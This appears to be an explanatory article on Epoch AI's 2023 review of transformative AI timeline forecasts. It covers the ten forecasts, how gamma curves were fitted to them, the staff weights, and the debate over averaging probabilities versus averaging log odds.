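# Epoch's 2023 review of transformative AI forecasts and how it weighted them

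## What the review asked and which ten forecasts it chose

Transformative AI (TAI) means artificial intelligence that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. A related concept, artificial general intelligence (AGI), means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Researchers have tried for decades to predict when either will arrive. The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would come in 2010, and by 1999 had moved the date to 2040, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). By the early 2020s many forecasters gave probabilities instead of single dates. They used very different methods, and some of their results differed by centuries.

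On 17 January 2023 Keith Wynroe, David Atkinson and Jaime Sevilla of the research group Epoch AI published *Literature review of transformative artificial intelligence timelines*. They revised it later that month, when one of the forecasting teams it covers issued new numbers. They wrote for readers who were new to the field and could not easily tell which forecasts to trust. The review summarizes ten forecasts, tabulates their probabilities, and gives the weights that eight Epoch staff members put on each. With those weights, the median arrival date was 2089 for forecasts from explicit models and 2045 for forecasts from human judgment. Wynroe, Atkinson and Sevilla meant the review to be descriptive, and warned that the staff weights did not necessarily reflect anyone's final opinion about when transformative AI would come. An online tool let readers enter their own weights. Van der Merwe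 and Stafforini called the review the best existing summary of what people knew about AI timelines in *AI timelines, AI skepticism, and lock-in*, an issue of their newsletter from the same period.

### Terms, families and the rule of selection

The definition of TAI goes back to Holden Karnofsky, who in 2016 described it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, preferred the term to AGI because AI might reshape society without thinking like a person. They also compared four published definitions and found all of them somewhat ambiguous, since none specified what "comparable to the industrial revolution" would look like. The same ambiguity affects the ten forecasts. Some are about economic upheaval, one is about a conversation test, and one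 is about the simulation of a human brain, so part of the spread between them comes from differences in what people were forecasting. The reviewers grouped them all as "TAI/AGI" and told readers to be wary of the combined figures for that reason.

An arrival curve (a cumulative distribution function) gives, for each year, the probability that TAI has arrived by then. A quantile is the year by which the curve reaches a given probability, and the 50% quantile is the median. The curve for the bio anchors model is at 8% in 2030, 47% in 2050 and 78% in 2100, so its 10% quantile falls in 2031 and its median in 2052. A curve need not reach 100%. A note to the forecast by the team Samotsvety (2023) gives the chance of AGI ever arriving as 80% to 90%, because an unrecoverable catastrophe might come first.

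The reviewers sorted the forecasts into two groups of five. Model-based forecasts are the outputs of explicit models with stated inputs, while judgment-based forecasts are the overall opinions of one or more people, given without such a model. The reviewers roughly matched the two groups to "prior-forming" and "posterior-forming" predictions. In Bayesian statistics, a prior is the probability someone holds before looking at particular evidence, and a posterior is the probability they hold afterwards. On this reading, a model supplies a starting point, and people then form a judgment by considering the models along with everything else they know. The match is loose because Bio anchors, a model-based forecast, already includes much evidence about modern machine learning, and its creator, Ajeya Cotra, also made one of the judgment-based forecasts, relying on the same model.

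Models also differ in how much detail they use. An inside view starts from details such as trends in computing power and algorithms, while an outside view starts from base rates and broad historical patterns. The reviewers classed bio anchors and a model of whole brain emulation as inside views, and both have medians between 2050 and 2065. They classed a model built on Laplace's rule of succession, a count of scientific insights and a model of economic growth phases as outside views, and all three have medians after 2100.

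The reviewers required each forecast to have a reasonably detailed explanation and to be easy to summarize in probabilities. An individual's opinion also had to be influential. They therefore excluded Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast, which they thought was less fully explained, and David Roodman's *Modelling the Human Trajectory*, a study of long-run growth that they considered influential but that has no explicit forecast.

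The review also leaves out market prices. In January 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued that TAI would raise real interest rates (rates after inflation), whether it sped up growth or raised the risk of extinction. Rates were not high, so, as van der Merwe and Stafforini summarise the argument, either TAI was further off than many AI safety researchers assumed or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come. When a reader asked about market data, Sevilla replied that extracting a full probability distribution from interest rates takes several assumptions, for instance about growth after TAI, and that nobody had done this as far as Sevilla knew. The reply is fair, but the rule requiring a distribution meant that one of the main reasons for expecting a long wait had no influence on the averages.

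### How the five models work

**Bio anchors.** In a 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra asked when a developer could afford the computation it takes to train a transformative model. Cotra took the human brain as proof that some amount of computation is enough to produce general intelligence. Which amount is unclear, so the model divides its weight among six hypotheses. Each gives a quantity of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic, for training with the algorithms of 2020. In Epoch AI's explainer on the report, the central values and weights are:

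- Lifetime: what one brain computes from birth to age 32, adjusted upward to about 10^28 FLOP (5%).
- Neural network with a short horizon: about 10^32 FLOP (15%).
- Genome: about 10^33 FLOP (10%).
- Neural network with a medium horizon: about 3 × 10^34 FLOP (30%).
- Neural network with a long horizon: about 10^37 FLOP (20%).
- Evolution: everything that nervous systems have computed since the first neurons, about 10^41 FLOP (10%).

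The last 10% covers the possibility that all six are too low. The neural network hypotheses assume a system that does as much computation per second as a brain and has the number of parameters (adjustable values) usual for a network of that size. The genome hypothesis sets the number of parameters equal to the number of bytes in human DNA. A "horizon" is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change made the system better or worse. It runs from one second to about 17 minutes in the short case, and from 12 days to 32 years in the long one. Cotra named the horizon as the largest source of uncertainty.

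Cotra compared these requirements with three trends. Better algorithms halve the necessary computation every two to three years. The price of computation halves about every two and a half years, until it has fallen a millionfold. After 2025, spending on the largest training run doubles every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. If algorithms take two and a half years per halving, the three trends add up to 1.3 doublings a year, or a factor of ten roughly every two and a half years until one of the limits is reached. At that pace, it takes about 13 years to cross the gap of five powers of ten between the short and long horizons. A very large uncertainty about computation therefore becomes a moderate uncertainty about dates, as long as the trends continue.

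Strictly speaking, the result is the date when training becomes affordable. Cotra thought the model's probabilities were too high for the near term, because obstacles such as regulation could delay TAI, and too low for the long term, because researchers would probably find other ways to build it by then.

**Semi-informative priors.** In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson set nearly all such detail aside. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when a meeting at Dartmouth founded the field of AI. Each year this person learns how much effort has gone into AI research and whether anyone has built AGI. Davidson asked what this person should expect.

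One way to estimate the chance of AGI is Laplace's rule of succession, which treats each year as a trial with a constant but unknown chance of success and assumes that every possible value of that chance is equally likely beforehand. After n failures and no success, the probability that the next trial succeeds is 1/(n + 2). With 64 failures by 2020, that is 1/66, which gives about a 20% probability of AGI by 2036. But for the researchers at Dartmouth, the same rule would have given a 50% probability of AGI within a year and 91% within ten years, which is too high for an ambitious research project.

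Davidson therefore generalised the rule. The user chooses when to start counting, what counts as a trial, the probability 1/N that the first trial succeeds, and a number v of "virtual successes", which governs how slowly failures wear the probability down. After n failures the chance of success on the next trial is

1 / (N + n/v).

Laplace's rule is the case N = 2 and v = 1. Davidson's central choice is N = 300 and v = 1, with yearly trials from 1956. After 64 failures the chance for 2021 is 1/364; if that year fails too, the chance for 2022 is 1/365, and so on. The probability that all sixteen years to 2036 fail is

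363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379 ≈ 0.958,

since every number between the first and the last cancels. That leaves 4.2% for AGI by 2036, in agreement with the 4% in Davidson's report. One of Epoch's own explainers, *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), gives the first-trial probability itself as 4%. This is a slip: a value of 1/25 would produce about 15% by 2036.

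The estimate depends mostly on N. Davidson drew N from several classes of comparable events, including technologies that a serious scientific field was openly trying to build. Eleven such technologies had a median completion time of 75 years. Davidson thought the arguments from these classes fairly weak and favoured a range for N from 100 to 1,000, which gives a probability of AGI by 2036 from 9% down to 1.5%. The estimate also depends on the definition of a trial. The central estimate rises from 4% to 8% if a trial is a 1% increase in the total research effort to date, and to 15% if it is a 1% increase in the computation behind the largest AI system, because both quantities were growing fast. Davidson gave each of the three versions a weight of 30% and kept 10% for the possibility that AGI is unattainable. The simple weighted average is 0.3 × (4 + 8 + 15) ≈ 8%. Davidson's full calculation,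 which adjusts the weights for the failures so far and allows for a later starting date, also gives about 8%.

The method deliberately excludes evidence about how close AI has come to the goal. Davidson acknowledged that some people consider this the most important evidence, and offered the result as a prior for them to update.

**Insights.** The Median Group's model measures progress in discoveries, where Davidson's uses years. The group listed past advances at least as significant as the LSTM, a neural-network design from 1997, and fitted a straight line to the number accumulated since 1945. The user then states what share of the necessary insights researchers already have. Someone who thought researchers had half of them in 2020, after 75 years, would expect the other half by about 2095. Users without a firm opinion can choose a Pareto distribution, whose long tail leaves a large probability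 that most of the work lies ahead. In the review's version, the model gives a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2100 and a median date after 3000. Epoch AI's reviewers pointed out that progress could be slower than the straight line predicts if researchers picked the easy discoveries first, or faster if growing investment speeds up the rest.

**Whole brain emulation.** A computer running a faithful copy of a human brain would be a general intelligence even if nobody understood how intelligence works. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, estimated when this might become possible. It requires computing power that some project can afford, a scanner that can capture a whole brain, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working program. Sandberg simulated 100,000 futures, drawing random dates for hardware, scanning and neuroscience, and emulation arrived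 in each when the last of the three was ready. Requiring all three makes the forecast later. If each independently had an even chance of being ready by some year, the chance that all three were ready would be one in eight. Hardware came last in 56% of the simulated futures and neuroscience in 35%.

The median date is 2064, with a quarter of the probability before 2053 and a quarter after 2080. These dates assume that emulation arrives, but in a fifth of Sandberg's modeled futures hardware never becomes good enough. The review's figure of 88% by 2100 leaves out those futures, and multiplying it by four fifths to include them gives about 70%. Sandberg cautioned against reading much into the one-fifth figure, which was 51% in an earlier version of the paper that used different hardware data. The economist Robin Hanson objected on the blog Overcoming Bias that Sandberg's curve has the cost of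 computing stop falling too soon, by about 2040. Sandberg's later version adds a calculation without a lower limit on cost. TAI does not require emulation, which is a larger problem for the review's purpose. The reviewers suggested treating the model as something like a latest date for TAI if machine learning fails or proves very slow.

**Phase transitions.** The fifth model also draws on Hanson's work. Hanson estimates that world output doubled about every 100,000 years among foragers, every 1,000 years among farmers, and every decade or two since industrialisation. The foraging and farming phases ended after similar numbers of doublings, 8.9 and 7.5. The industrial phase has had roughly ten so far. Ege Erdil, a former researcher at Epoch AI, used the first two numbers to estimate how long the industrial phase would last, in an essay for a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus.

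Erdil assumed that the length of a phase follows an exponential distribution with an unknown rate, and simulated the outcome. It can also be worked out by hand. The three observations add up to 8.9 + 7.5 + 10 = 26.4 doublings and include two completed phases, so the probability that the present phase ends within x more doublings is

1 − (26.4 / (26.4 + x))².

For x = 2 this is 13.6%, which matches the 14% in Erdil's essay. The median is about 11 more doublings, or about 220 years at twenty years per doubling. By 2100 the formula gives roughly 24% for a transition from any cause, and the review lists 21% for TAI. Erdil put the chance that AI would cause the next transition at only 65% because an observer in 1400 would have been unlikely to predict that industry would cause the next one. AGI would follow soon after even a transition with another cause.

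Two data points cannot settle the shape of the distribution. Erdil also tried a Pareto distribution, which gives a median of about 175 further doublings on the same data, compared with 11 for the exponential. Erdil preferred the exponential because 175 doublings would probably exceed what physics allows, but still judged the bio anchors dates extremely optimistic. Justifying a median of two more doublings would take evidence six times more likely if the transition were coming early than if it were not, and Erdil thought the evidence then available was far weaker than that.

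### The five judgments

The largest group of experts comes from the 2022 survey by AI Impacts, an organisation that studies progress in AI. It contacted 4,271 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 of them (17%) replied. The reviewers noted that people who expect AI soon may have been more likely to reply. Metaculus, the site that hosted Erdil's essay, also pools its users' predictions. The review used its AGI forecast as of 11 October 2022, which combined predictions from 314 forecasters. Their record on other questions was good, but nobody could yet check their accuracy on questions that take so long to resolve.

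Samotsvety is a small team whose members had done well on Metaculus and in forecasting contests. Eight of them forecast when an AI would pass an "adversarial" Turing test, in which judges try to unmask the machine and the human participants try to prove themselves human. In Yagudin, Mann and Sempere (2023), *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, the AI passes if at least half of the judges rate it more human than at least a third of those participants. Epoch had asked for this update, in which the team's dates became considerably earlier. The reviewers attributed much of the change to a shift from outside-view to inside-view models.

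The other two judgments come from individuals. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved the median from about 2050 to about 2040, citing a lower bar for what counts as transformative, better prospects for training on short tasks, and surprisingly fast progress. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two in three by 2100, and on the blog Cold Takes called bio anchors the most informative forecast of transformative AI. Both opinions draw on bio anchors, which the review also counts separately, so their rough agreement with it is weak confirmation.

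Some entries in the table are readings from curves that the reviewers fitted to the few points a forecast supplies.

| Forecast | Type | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bio anchors | Model, inside view | 8% | 47% | 78% | 2052 |
| Semi-informative priors | Model, outside view | 6% | 11% | 20% | after 2100 |
| Insights | Model, outside view | 4% | 8% | 15% | after 3000 |
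| Whole brain emulation | Model, inside view | 1% | 25% | 88% | 2064 |
| Phase transitions | Model, outside view | 3% | 8% | 21% | after 2100 |
| AI Impacts survey | Judgment | 12% | 40% | 74% | 2059 |
| Metaculus | Judgment | 29% | 63% | 83% | 2039 |
| Samotsvety | Judgment | 28% | 60% | 89% | 2043 |
| Cotra | Judgment | 15% | 60% | 97% | 2040 |
| Karnofsky | Judgment | 24% | 44% | 67% | 2060 |

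## Turning the forecasts into comparable curves and setting the weights

To average ten forecasts, Epoch AI needed a probability from each one for every year, but most forecasters had given only a few. Karnofsky, for instance, gave figures only for 2036, 2060 and 2100. Epoch AI filled the gaps by fitting a gamma distribution to each forecast's known pairs of year and probability. Eight staff members then said how much they trusted each forecast.

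### Fitting a curve to a few points

The gamma distribution is a family of curves with two adjustable numbers, a shape k and a scale θ. If t counts the years from the date of the forecast, the probability of arrival around year t is proportional to

t^(k−1) · e^(−t/θ).

The arrival curve at t gives the total probability of arrival before t. When k is 1, the chance of arrival in the next year, given none so far, stays constant. When k is above 1, that chance starts at zero and rises, and when k is below 1, it is highest at first and then falls. A program fits the curve by searching for the k and θ that bring it closest to the stated points.

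Epoch took this procedure from AI Impacts' surveys of machine-learning researchers. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, asked some respondents for the years by which the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and others for the probability 10, 25 and 50 years ahead. They fitted a gamma curve to each person's three answers by least squares and averaged the curves. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), which supplied one of the ten forecasts, repeated the method. The surveys needed full curves because the two kinds of question share no common points, and the answers differ a great deal. In 2022 the median was 29 years away for people who named years and 46 for people who named probabilities, according to AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*

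A curve with two adjustable numbers can pass exactly through two points, but generally not through three. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, examined how this affected the 2023 survey. Where the gamma curve fitted badly, it tended to match two answers and miss the third, which was always the 10% or the 90% answer. One respondent gave the event a 90% probability within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. Least squares allows this because it penalises a miss of a few percentage points equally near 50% and near certainty, where such a miss can turn odds of 9 to 1 into odds of thousands to one. Adamczewski also found that nobody had justified using a gamma curve. Replacing it with curves that pass through every answer hardly changed the survey's overall result, because there were many fits and most were acceptable. That is less reassuring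 for Epoch's review, which has five curves in each family and gives some of them nearly half the weight.

The distortion is clearest in Samotsvety's forecast because the team published its own aggregate. Epoch fitted a curve to each of the eight members' answers and combined the curves.

| | Samotsvety's own aggregate | Epoch's refit |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 30% | 28% |
| By 2050 | 63% | 60% |
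| By 2100 | 82% | 89% |
| 10% date | 2026 | 2024 |
| Median | 2041 | 2043 |
| 90% date | 2164 | 2104 |

Refitting changes the middle of the curve little but moves both ends earlier. The refitted curve reaches 10% before 2025, earlier than the 10% date any of the eight forecasters gave. It reaches 90% in 2104, and only two of the eight expected it by then. Two others gave no 90% date because they put the chance of AGI ever arriving at 80% to 90%. A gamma curve cannot represent that view, since it always rises to 100%.

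One of those two, whom Samotsvety lists as F1, gave answers that show how a single feature of the curve can cause both errors. F1 gave 10% by 2028, 39% by 2030, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. A gamma curve starting in 2023 with shape 0.66 and scale 30 years passes almost exactly through the three middle answers, but it reaches 10% before the end of 2023 and gives 96% by 2100. Only a gamma curve with a shape below 1 slows down after 2034 as much as F1's answers do, and any such curve rises most steeply at the start.

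Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) had met the same difficulty in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, which also fitted gamma curves to a survey. Fifteen of their 164 respondents gave at least one date more than 5,000 years away, which they took to mean "never". They could not analyse those answers numerically, so they discarded them. Dropping the most sceptical answers makes the aggregate forecast earlier, much as forcing the curve up to 100% does.

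Epoch fitted a curve to Karnofsky's forecast twice. It first entered the "more than 10%" by 2036 as exactly 10%. A reader pointed out that this would predictably give too low a figure, and suggested fitting only the other two points and checking that the result for 2036 was above 10%. Epoch did so and added a warning about the extrapolation. The new curve is well above 10% in 2036. A gamma curve counted from 2022, with shape 0.5 and scale 167 years, gives 50% by 2060 and two thirds by 2100, and reproduces the review's figures of 24% by 2030 and 44% by 2050. It gives about 32% by 2036. That is consistent with "more than 10%", but few people would describe a chance of nearly one in three that way. The review's 10% date for Karnofsky, 2024, also comes from the shape of the curve, not from anything Karnofsky wrote.

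The row for the phase-transitions model has a more obvious error. It lists an 8% probability by 2050 but 2042 as the year the probability reaches 10%, which is impossible because an arrival curve never falls. Linear interpolation between the row's 2050 and 2100 entries would put the 10% date at about 2058.

All this makes the 10% and 90% dates much less reliable than the medians. A reader who checks the 10% column to see how soon TAI might come is often reading a date produced by the curve fitting rather than by the original forecast.

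### Different events on one axis

The fitted curves put every forecast on the same axis, but the forecasts are of different events. The AI Impacts respondents forecast "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They were asked to consider only whether this was feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it. Samotsvety's Turing test compares the AI with a person who answers knowledge questions better than 95% of the population. The team acknowledged that judges might still be able to identify an AI long after it had become economically valuable, and told its forecasters to follow the spirit of the definition. Karnofsky and Cotra had economic and social transformation in mind, which could happen before an AI passes such a test or well after.

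The two forecasts also assumed different conditions. AI Impacts asked its respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", while Samotsvety allowed for disruption. Samotsvety's forecasters thought AGI by 2030 was roughly 20% more likely if China did not blockade or invade Taiwan. Two forecasters with the same views about AI could therefore have answered the two questions differently.

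The AI Impacts surveys also suggest how much wording alone can change a forecast. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked one group of researchers when machines would outperform people at all tasks, and another when all occupations would be fully automatable. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the dates should be close, but the medians were 2047 and 2116. In the 2022 survey they were 2060 and 2164. The review used only the 2022 answer about tasks, with its original figure of 2059. If it had used the answer about occupations, the survey would have had by far the latest median of the five judgments. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap, but suggested that some respondents may have read the second question as being about adoption, and that thinking through particular jobs beforehand may have changed people's minds.

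Better definitions would not remove all the disagreement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, found that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about AI timelines. But the review's table doesn't show how much of the difference between two rows comes from disagreement and how much from different definitions.

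### The weights of eight staff members

Eight Epoch staff members estimated how likely each model's assumptions and method were to be essentially accurate, and how likely each person or group behind the judgment-based forecasts was to be well calibrated on this problem. (Forecasters are well calibrated if events they give, say, a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time.) Epoch then scaled each staff member's answers to add up to one, separately for the models and the judgments, and took the plain average across the eight people.

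| Forecast | Lowest weight | Highest weight | Mean of the printed weights | Average stated in the review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bio anchors | 0.14 | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Semi-informative priors | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Insights | 0 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Whole brain emulation | 0 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Phase transitions | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| AI Impacts survey | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
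| Metaculus | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Samotsvety | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Cotra | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Karnofsky | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

For bio anchors and phase transitions, the stated averages do not match the individual weights printed beside them, and the gaps are too large to be explained by rounding. But using the individual weights would raise the models' combined probability for 2050 by only a fraction of a percentage point.

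The staff's disagreement over the weights matters far more. One person put 0.83 on bio anchors, while another put 0.14 on it and 0.79 on the three outside-view models combined. The first person's weights give about 40% when applied to the models' probabilities for 2050, and the second person's give about 16%. The published 27% is a compromise between people who disagreed about whether to forecast AI from its technical details or from history.

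Scaling the answers to sum to one also discards the probability that all the models are wrong. Suppose someone gives bio anchors a 30% chance of being essentially accurate and the other four models 30% between them, leaving a 40% chance that all five are wrong. After scaling, bio anchors has a weight of 0.5, the same as if that person had been sure one of the five was right and had given bio anchors 50%. The question about calibration has a different weakness, since several forecasters can be well calibrated at once, and a well-calibrated forecaster can still be too vague to be useful.

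Epoch gave some of the reasons for its staff's weights. The staff put little weight on whole brain emulation because current AI has little to do with emulating brains, and because the model relies on projections of computing power that turned out wrong. They disagreed about the AI Impacts survey partly because its respondents had chosen to take part. Samotsvety and Metaculus scored well because most of the staff knew their work and trusted their forecasting. That trust had a narrow basis. Samotsvety warned that its track record comes mostly from questions about geopolitics and technology that resolve within twelve months, while Epoch's staff were judging a forecast that runs to 2100.

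### Forecasts that influence one another

When the review came out, one reader objected that its forecasters had learned from each other. The reader wrote that Cotra and Karnofsky had discussed the subject at length and that the Metaculus and Samotsvety forecasters already knew bio anchors, so counting them all separately would count the same opinion several times. The reader called this an echo chamber and therefore trusted full outside views, such as semi-informative priors, much more.

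Like bio anchors, the semi-informative priors model influenced other forecasts, since some Samotsvety members gave it substantial weight. Among the eight staff members, those who trusted bio anchors also tended to trust Cotra's own forecast, with a correlation of about 0.6.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth only as much as some smaller number of independent ones. In the simplest case, n forecasts have errors of the same typical size and every pair of errors has the correlation ρ. Their average is then as precise as the average of

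n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasts. With five forecasts and a correlation of 0.5, that is 5/3, or fewer than two. Adding more forecasts of the same kind could never bring the number above 1/ρ, which here is two. Nobody knows the true correlation between the five judgments, but it would not have to be extreme for their agreement to mean much less than it seems to.

Correlation should also affect the weights. In 1969 the economists J. M. Bates and Clive Granger worked out the weights that minimize a combined forecast's error, given the size of each forecast's errors and the correlations between them. If three forecasts are equally accurate, and two have errors correlated at 0.8 while the third is independent, the best weights are about 0.26 for each of the two and 0.47 for the third. Epoch's staff judged each forecast on its trustworthiness, and their procedure has no step that reduces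 the weight of a forecast that largely repeats another.

The objection has limits. People who form an overall judgment are supposed to consult the available models, so some overlap is a sign that they did their work. Epoch also kept models and judgments apart, so bio anchors doesn't count twice within a single average. And independence doesn't make an outside view accurate. In the example above, the third forecast's larger weight is justified only because it is as accurate as the others.

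### When chosen weights beat equal ones

In practice, giving better forecasters more weight often doesn't improve the combined forecast. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than fifty years of research and finds that simple averages are hard to beat, even with weighting schemes that should be better in theory. Forecasters call this the forecast combination puzzle. In the M4 competition, a large contest between forecasting methods, a combination with equal weights came third on the yearly series. A study of forecasts of GDP growth and unemployment found few weighting schemes that outperformed the simple average.

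The usual explanation is that weights have to be estimated from limited data, and the estimation errors cancel the benefit of weighting. In *Getting More Wisdom from the Crowd*, Huang, Broomell and Golman devised a test of whether there are enough past judgments from each person to trust a weighted average, and warned that with only a few, the weights may just add noise. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) offers another reason: the uncertainty in the underlying forecasts can easily be much larger than the difference the weights make.

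Epoch's weights came from human judgment, which has an even worse record. *The Accuracy of Combining Judgemental and Statistical Forecasts* reports experiments on 68 monthly data series in which simple averaging combined people's forecasts far better than unsystematic judgment did. In *Combining forecasts*, Fischer and Harvey (1999) studied what would help people do better. Participants who learned the outcome after each round improved, but they still did not significantly beat the average, because they weighted the forecasts inconsistently from one round to the next. They beat it when they also saw an updated record of each forecaster's errors. Epoch's staff had no such record for forecasts of TAI. Averaging eight people's weights should have removed some of the inconsistency, but not any mistake they shared.

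The best evidence for unequal weights comes from a method developed by the risk analyst Roger Cooke. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) describes the method. Experts answer the questions of interest and also test questions from their own field, whose answers they don't know but the analysts do or soon will. One test question asked how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef tested positive for salmonella (the answer was 200). Experts usually give a range as well as a best estimate. Their weight depends on how often the truth falls where they said it would and on how narrow their ranges are. Those who do too badly on the first measure get no weight.

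An early check on questions held back from the weighting favoured the method in only 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Colson and Cooke found an advantage in 26 of 33 later studies. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended the count to 42 of 49, with 530 experts and 580 test questions. They also shuffled answers at random among the experts on each panel, and the shuffled panels almost never showed differences in skill as large as the real ones. Some experts really are better than others. (Cooke invented the method and co-wrote both of these evaluations.)

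Performance weighting adds less accuracy than the headline 65% improvement implies. Cooke and colleagues got that figure by using the average of the experts' best estimates as their baseline, which had a typical error 1.65 times that of the performance-weighted combination. The baseline's error was also 1.46 times that of an equally weighted combination of the experts' full distributions, so most of the improvement comes from asking experts for full distributions and combining them. The performance weights reduce the remaining error by about 12%. On held-back questions, the performance-weighted combinations were more precise than the equally weighted ones but scored lower on statistical accuracy, at 0.43 against 0.54.

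Epoch could not have applied Cooke's method to the arrival of TAI itself, and in 2026 Sarma and colleagues still listed the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Short-term questions about AI could have partly tested the human forecasters. In 2018, Gruetzemacher and colleagues had asked their respondents four such questions, including whether an AI would beat a professional team at the video game Dota 2. These questions would be of little use for testing the models, most of which make no predictions about the next year or two.

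Without test results, the natural comparison is with equal weights. They change the result for the judgment-based forecasts little, since an arithmetic average gives 53% by 2050, against 57% with the staff's weights. They change the result for the models more, lowering the probability from 27% to 20% by 2050 and from 54% to 44% by 2100, which moves the median from 2089 to after 2100. This does not make the later date a better estimate, because the research on simple averages mostly concerns forecasts of the same quantity that people can check repeatedly, unlike the five models. Equal weights would also give a fifth of the total to whole brain emulation, which the reviewers regarded as a sort of latest date, and three fifths to outside views, only because the list contains three of them.

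## Combining the forecasts, and how far the result depends on the method

Epoch AI combined the five models by taking a weighted arithmetic mean of their probabilities, and the five judgments by taking a weighted geometric mean of their odds. Forecasters disagree about which formula is better, but for dates up to 2100, the choice of formula affects the review's results less than the choice of weights does.

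### The two formulas

Let p₁ to p₅ be the five probabilities for a given year and w₁ to w₅ the weights, which add up to one. The linear average is

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₅p₅.

Epoch AI justified its weighted average by supposing that one of the models has the right assumptions. The probability of TAI by 2050 is then the sum of the models' forecasts, each multiplied by the probability that the model's assumptions hold. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, derive the same condition: averaging is correct when one of several alternatives applies and nobody knows which.

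The other formula starts by turning each probability into odds, O = p/(1 − p), so that 75% becomes 3. The combined odds are

O = O₁^w₁ × O₂^w₂ × … × O₅^w₅,

and the combined probability is O/(1 + O). This amounts to averaging the logarithms of the odds.

The formulas differ most when a probability is close to 0 or 1. With equal weights, forecasts of 10% and 1% combine to 5.5% under the linear average and 3.2% under the geometric mean of odds. If the lower forecast falls to 0.1%, the linear average falls only slightly, to 5.05%, while the geometric mean falls to 1.0%.

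Epoch AI combined the judgments using the geometric mean of odds because each judgment already takes many considerations into account, and because it regarded this method as best practice in forecasting. Sevilla had recommended the method as a default in 2021, citing a comparison on 69 geopolitical questions in which it beat both the linear average and the median. Sevilla made an exception for models with mutually exclusive assumptions, giving the example of a TAI forecast that first assumes one technical route and then another. The review therefore follows Sevilla's earlier advice almost exactly.

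### The dispute over averaging odds

Sevilla's main theoretical argument for the geometric mean of odds was that it has a property statisticians call external Bayesianity: the result is the same whether forecasters update on new evidence before or after their forecasts are combined. Suppose everyone agrees that some new evidence is nine times as likely if TAI arrives by 2050 as if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, each forecaster multiplies their odds by nine. Forecasts of 10% and 50% combine to 25%, which the evidence raises to 75%. If the forecasters update first, they reach 50% and 90%, which also combine to 75%. The linear average gives 79% if the forecasts are combined first and 70% if they are updated first. Neyman and Roughgarden, in *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*, call the geometric rule the most natural one with this property.

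But evidence about TAI is also evidence about the forecasters. Suppose the new evidence had a 90% chance of appearing if TAI arrives by 2050 and a 10% chance if not. The forecaster who put TAI by 2050 at 50% would have given this evidence a 50% chance of appearing, and the one who put it at 10% would have given it an 18% chance. Someone who thinks that one of the two is right should therefore shift the weights from equal to 0.74 and 0.26. With those weights, the linear average of the updated forecasts is 79%, the same as the result of averaging first and then updating. The linear average therefore passes the test too, provided the weights change with the evidence.

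Mennen, in *Average probabilities, not log odds*, objected that the geometric rule can break the laws of probability. Suppose three experts consider three events, exactly one of which must happen, and each expert gives a different event 50% and the other two 25%. Averaging the log odds gives each event 32.5%, which adds up to 97.5%. Defenders of the rule reply that one can rescale the results to total 100%, as Neyman and Roughgarden's definition does. Mennen answered that the probability of the first event then depends on whether anyone asks about the other two.

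The review combines the odds separately for each year, so its result depends on how the possible dates are divided. Applied to the five judgments, the rule gives 57% for TAI by 2050 if the only alternatives are "by 2050" and "later". Splitting "later" into 2050 to 2100 and after 2100, then rescaling the probabilities to sum to 100%, gives 59%. This inconsistency is much smaller than the other uncertainties in the forecast.

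Mennen's further claim that averaging log odds is never correct goes too far. In *Support for Geometric Pooling*, Baccelli and Stewart (2023) showed that when people start from a common prior, geometric pooling can match what a full Bayesian would conclude from hearing their opinions. Under standard assumptions, linear pooling can do so only in trivial cases. A commenter on Mennen's post also simulated calibrated experts who check the same evolving situation at random times. Averaging their log odds did better because the more extreme forecasts tended to come from experts who had looked later and knew more. Mennen first objected that these experts were overconfident, then withdrew the objection.

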